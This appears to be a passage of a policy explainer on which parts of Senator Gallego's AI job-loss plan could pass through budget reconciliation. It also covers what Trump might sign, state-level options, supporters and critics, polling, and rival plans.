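Reconciliation avoids the filibuster for taxes and spending. It has four steps:

1. Both chambers adopt a budget resolution, which tells certain committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. The president has no say in this.
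2. The committees write the changes, which go into a single bill.
3. The Senate limits debate to 20 hours and passes the bill by simple majority.
4. The president signs or vetoes it.

The Byrd rule limits what the bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the federal budget, or whose effect is "merely incidental" to its main purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, judges whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. The bill also can't add to deficits after the period it covers, which is usually ten years.

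In 2021, Democrats tried to pass a $15 minimum wage this way. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, partly because higher wages would make long-term care more expensive for the government. Supporters argued that such a large effect was not incidental, but the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled against them. Her decision makes sense, since the main purpose of a minimum wage is to change what private employers pay.

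Senator Bernie Sanders forced a vote on the $15 minimum wage anyway and lost 42 to 58. Eight members of the Democratic caucus voted against him. Most of those eight have left the Senate or are about to leave. But several incoming Democrats represent states that usually favor Republicans, and a $20 minimum may worry them more than $15 worried their predecessors. Democrats can lose only five votes, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie against them.

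### Which parts could pass by simple majority?

| Proposal | Senate votes needed | Reason or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Data center tax, robot tax, higher capital gains tax | Simple majority | Congress created a 1% tax on share buybacks through reconciliation in 2022 |
| Public service jobs program | Simple majority | The House funded a Civilian Climate Corps in its 2021 reconciliation bill, which stalled in the Senate |
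| Higher unemployment benefits, apprenticeship grants | Simple majority | Congress extended unemployment benefits through reconciliation in 2021 |
| $20 minimum wage | 60 | The parliamentarian's 2021 ruling |
| Card check, ban on captive audience meetings, sectoral bargaining | 60 | Changes to labor law with little direct effect on the federal budget |
| Caps on automation, required human operators, merger ban, leave mandate, rules on job advertisements | 60 | Rules for private companies, not taxes or spending |

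Of the parts most directly about AI job loss, Democrats could pass the jobs program and the taxes by themselves through reconciliation, but not the duty to bargain over technology or the caps on automation. A reconciliation bill could help the insurer's 30 claims handlers after they lost their jobs, but couldn't require the insurer to negotiate first.

Under the rule on future deficits, the jobs program would also need either permanent revenue or an end date. Gallego's data center tax would suit a permanent program better than ending bonus depreciation would, because the tax would bring in money every year.

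Some labor proposals could be rewritten as taxes or fines. After the 2021 ruling, Wyden suggested taxing large corporations that paid low wages, but Democrats dropped the idea within days. Later that year, the House put fines for employers that break labor law into its reconciliation bill. Fines raise some revenue, so they have a better chance than card check, but the parliamentarian might still find that they are mainly meant to change how employers behave.

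### What might Trump sign?

Trump could also veto a reconciliation bill. Binder says that for the next two years reconciliation is "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool." Philip Wallach of the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute expects Democrats to pass some popular bills that they know Trump will veto, to show voters what they would do after 2028.

Even a vetoed bill can help its supporters prepare a later one. In January 2016, President Obama vetoed a Republican reconciliation bill that would have repealed much of his health care law. Writing it showed Republicans which provisions the Senate's rules allowed, although their next attempt, under Trump in 2017, failed by one vote. Gallego's jobs program could benefit even more from this kind of preparation because it still lacks both a legal definition of an AI-displaced worker and an official cost estimate.

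A smaller minimum wage increase might become law. The last federal increase passed in 2007, when Democrats also controlled Congress under a Republican president. They attached it to a bill that funded the Iraq war and included tax breaks for small businesses, and George W. Bush signed it. That increase, from $5.15 to $7.25 over two years, was 41 percent, while Gallego's would be 176 percent.

Trump called the $7.25 federal minimum wage "a very low number" in December 2024 and said he would consider raising it, but the following month his Treasury secretary opposed an increase. Some Republicans have proposed increases. In 2023, a group of senators that included Vance proposed $11 in return for mandatory checks on workers' immigration status. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri co-wrote a $15 bill in 2025. A deal between $11 and $15 is therefore conceivable, though unlikely.

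Hawley has also worked with Democrat Cory Booker on the Faster Labor Contracts Act, so it is one of the union measures more likely to win Republican votes. Binder thinks a bill moderate enough to attract four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, since few senators are in the middle. But Casey Burgat, a former Congressional Research Service specialist, sees little room for bipartisan laws now.

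Democrats will be able to block Trump's nominees, including those for the NLRB, without Republican help. Blocking NLRB nominees could prevent further rulings against unions, but the board needs three members to decide cases, and employers who want to delay a union would benefit if it had fewer.

### What states could do alone

States can pursue parts of the plan without federal action. *State and Local Policymakers Should Raise Standards and Build Power for Workers*, from the Center for American Progress, offers 21 ideas for 2027 and beyond on pay, job standards and unions. Thirty states already have minimum wages above $7.25. Arizona could also raise its low maximum unemployment benefit or require paid vacation.

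States have much less power over private-sector unions because federal law generally prevents them from changing how those unions form or bargain. Arizona therefore could not give the insurer's claims handlers card check. In 2025, New York and California passed laws letting state agencies take over some cases that the NLRB was failing to handle, but federal judges blocked both.

States can give bargaining rights to workers whom federal law leaves out. In 2024, Massachusetts voters approved a system that lets ride-hailing drivers negotiate with the whole industry at once. In 2025, California passed a law letting its ride-hailing drivers unionize. These are small versions of the sectoral bargaining Gallego favored in June, and they will provide evidence on how it works in the United States.

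A public jobs program would be harder for states to afford. Arizona has about 2 percent of the country's population, so its share of a million jobs would be roughly 20,000. At $52,000 each, they would cost just over $1 billion a year, or about 6 percent of the state's general fund. States generally have to balance their budgets, so they would have less money for the program in a recession, when more people needed it. A state tax on data centers could help pay for the jobs, but companies could avoid it by building in another state.

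### Supporters and opponents

Gallego's office published a collection of favorable reactions titled "What They Are Saying" on October 14, which Targeted News Service distributed. Senators' staff choose the quotes in such releases, so the bills and agendas that organizations back are a better guide to the plan's support.

The AFL-CIO's agenda for the new Congress overlaps with Gallego's plan on several points. At a November 10 press conference with members of the Congressional Labor Caucus, the federation's president, Liz Shuler, called for the PRO Act, a higher minimum wage and "humans in control" of AI. Gruenberg reports that she also raised the possibility of extending labor law to domestic and gig workers. Gallego wants bargaining rights for all workers, presumably including those groups. Shuler's support makes the shared measures more likely to get a vote, though it is not an endorsement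 of his whole plan.

Some union leaders have publicly backed a different plan, Senator Mark Kelly's bill. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien and American Federation of Teachers president Randi Weingarten praised it in statements Kelly published in September. Unions can support more than one plan, but a written bill gives them something specific to lobby for.

Boan reports that business groups in Arizona oppose the $20 minimum wage, and Reason's *Ruben Gallego's plan to save America's middle class* (2026) criticizes the taxes and the union target. NOTUS expected business and Republicans to strongly resist sectoral bargaining. It also expected people to Gallego's left to complain that he does too little about the power of technology companies. The criticism from the left may matter more in a presidential primary than in the Senate, where the harder task is to persuade moderate Democrats.

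### What do voters think?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a Quinnipiac poll described in Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026), 70 percent said so, and more than half thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives. The table adds older polls on other parts of the plan, with each question in condensed form:

| Subject | Poll | Question | Result |
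|---|---|---|---|
| AI and jobs | Quinnipiac, 2026 | Will widespread use of AI change the number of available jobs? | 70% expected fewer |
| AI and jobs | Pew Research Center, 2024 | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | 64% said fewer |
| Public jobs | Civis Analytics, 2018 | Are you for or against guaranteeing every adult a job, paid for by higher taxes on incomes above $200,000? | 52% for, 29% against |
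| Unions | Gallup, 2025 | Do you approve or disapprove of labor unions? | 68% approved |
| Data centers | Heatmap, 2025 | Would you support or oppose a data center near where you live? | 44% support, 42% oppose |

These results are encouraging for Gallego, but none of the questions describes his proposals. The Civis question describes a job for everyone, funded by rich taxpayers, which probably increased support. People may feel differently about a program that excludes those who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI. Someone can approve of unions and still prefer secret ballots to card check. Heatmap's question is about where to put data centers, not how to tax them, and opinions may have changed as companies have built more of them.

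Ballot measures are a better test than polls, because voters decide on an actual law and hear from both sides. In November 2024, voters in Missouri and Alaska, two states that Trump won easily, approved a $15 minimum wage. On the same day, Californians narrowly rejected an $18 minimum. High inflation may have made Californians worry about prices, but the result suggests that voters would be much less willing to support a $20 national minimum than a $15 one.

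### How rival plans would respond to AI job loss

Senator Mark Kelly's plan is the most detailed of the Democratic alternatives. His AI Horizon Fund would support training, strengthen the safety net, and help displaced workers start businesses. The bill's supporters include Erika McEntarfer, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary. Kelly's approach would mainly help people move into new jobs, while Gallego would also try to slow the loss of existing ones.

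The Working Families Party, a progressive party that often backs Democrats, is closer to Gallego on government action. It wants a program to place Americans in union jobs, and more than two dozen Democratic candidates and representatives support its platform, according to Mother Jones. Unlike the jobs in Gallego's plan, these would come with union membership from the start.

Representative Ro Khanna and Senator Chris Murphy emphasize pay more. Both support a $25 minimum wage, and Khanna also backed California's 2023 bill to keep trained people in driverless trucks. Murphy (2026), in *Democrats Must Propose Solutions as Big as the Problems Americans are Facing*, describes a man who worked at Walmart for 17 years and then had to live on Social Security and food stamps. A higher minimum wage would help a claims handler who took a shop job after being laid off, but it wouldn't save the original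 job.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has relied more on training. In August 2025, he announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM to teach students AI skills. He has vetoed several bills to limit automation, including the one on trucks that Khanna supported. His approach could help young people compete for jobs that involve AI, but it offers little to people whose occupations are disappearing.

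The centrist Democratic group Third Way wants communities to get more from data centers without stopping their construction. Its paper *No Free Ride* cites Jay, Maine, which lost a fifth of its tax base when the largest paper mill closed. Jay has since secured a $550 million data center that should create hundreds of construction jobs and more than 100 permanent ones. If the permanent total is close to 100, that is about $5 million of investment per permanent job. Deals like this can replace a town's lost tax revenue, but they create too few jobs to employ many of the people AI displaces.

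Some Republicans want to measure the problem first. In November 2025, Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes another bipartisan effort from July. A program like Gallego's would depend on better data, though the data would not directly help displaced workers. Hawley has gone further than most of his party on automation, saying that only humans should drive cars and trucks.

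The Trump administration focuses on preparing workers for the opportunities it expects AI to create. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for more AI training, money for rapid retraining and federal research on how AI affects employment. The tax law passed that month opened federal Pell grants to job training courses as short as eight weeks. Trump has also set a goal of more than a million new apprentices a year. These measures would help people who can move into growing occupations, but they include no public jobs or limits on automation.

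A White House spokeswoman told Stevenson that Trump is willing to work with Democrats, but not on what she called "radical left policies". Apprenticeships may be the easiest place to start, since both Trump and Gallego want more of them and Congress could pay for them in its annual spending bills.
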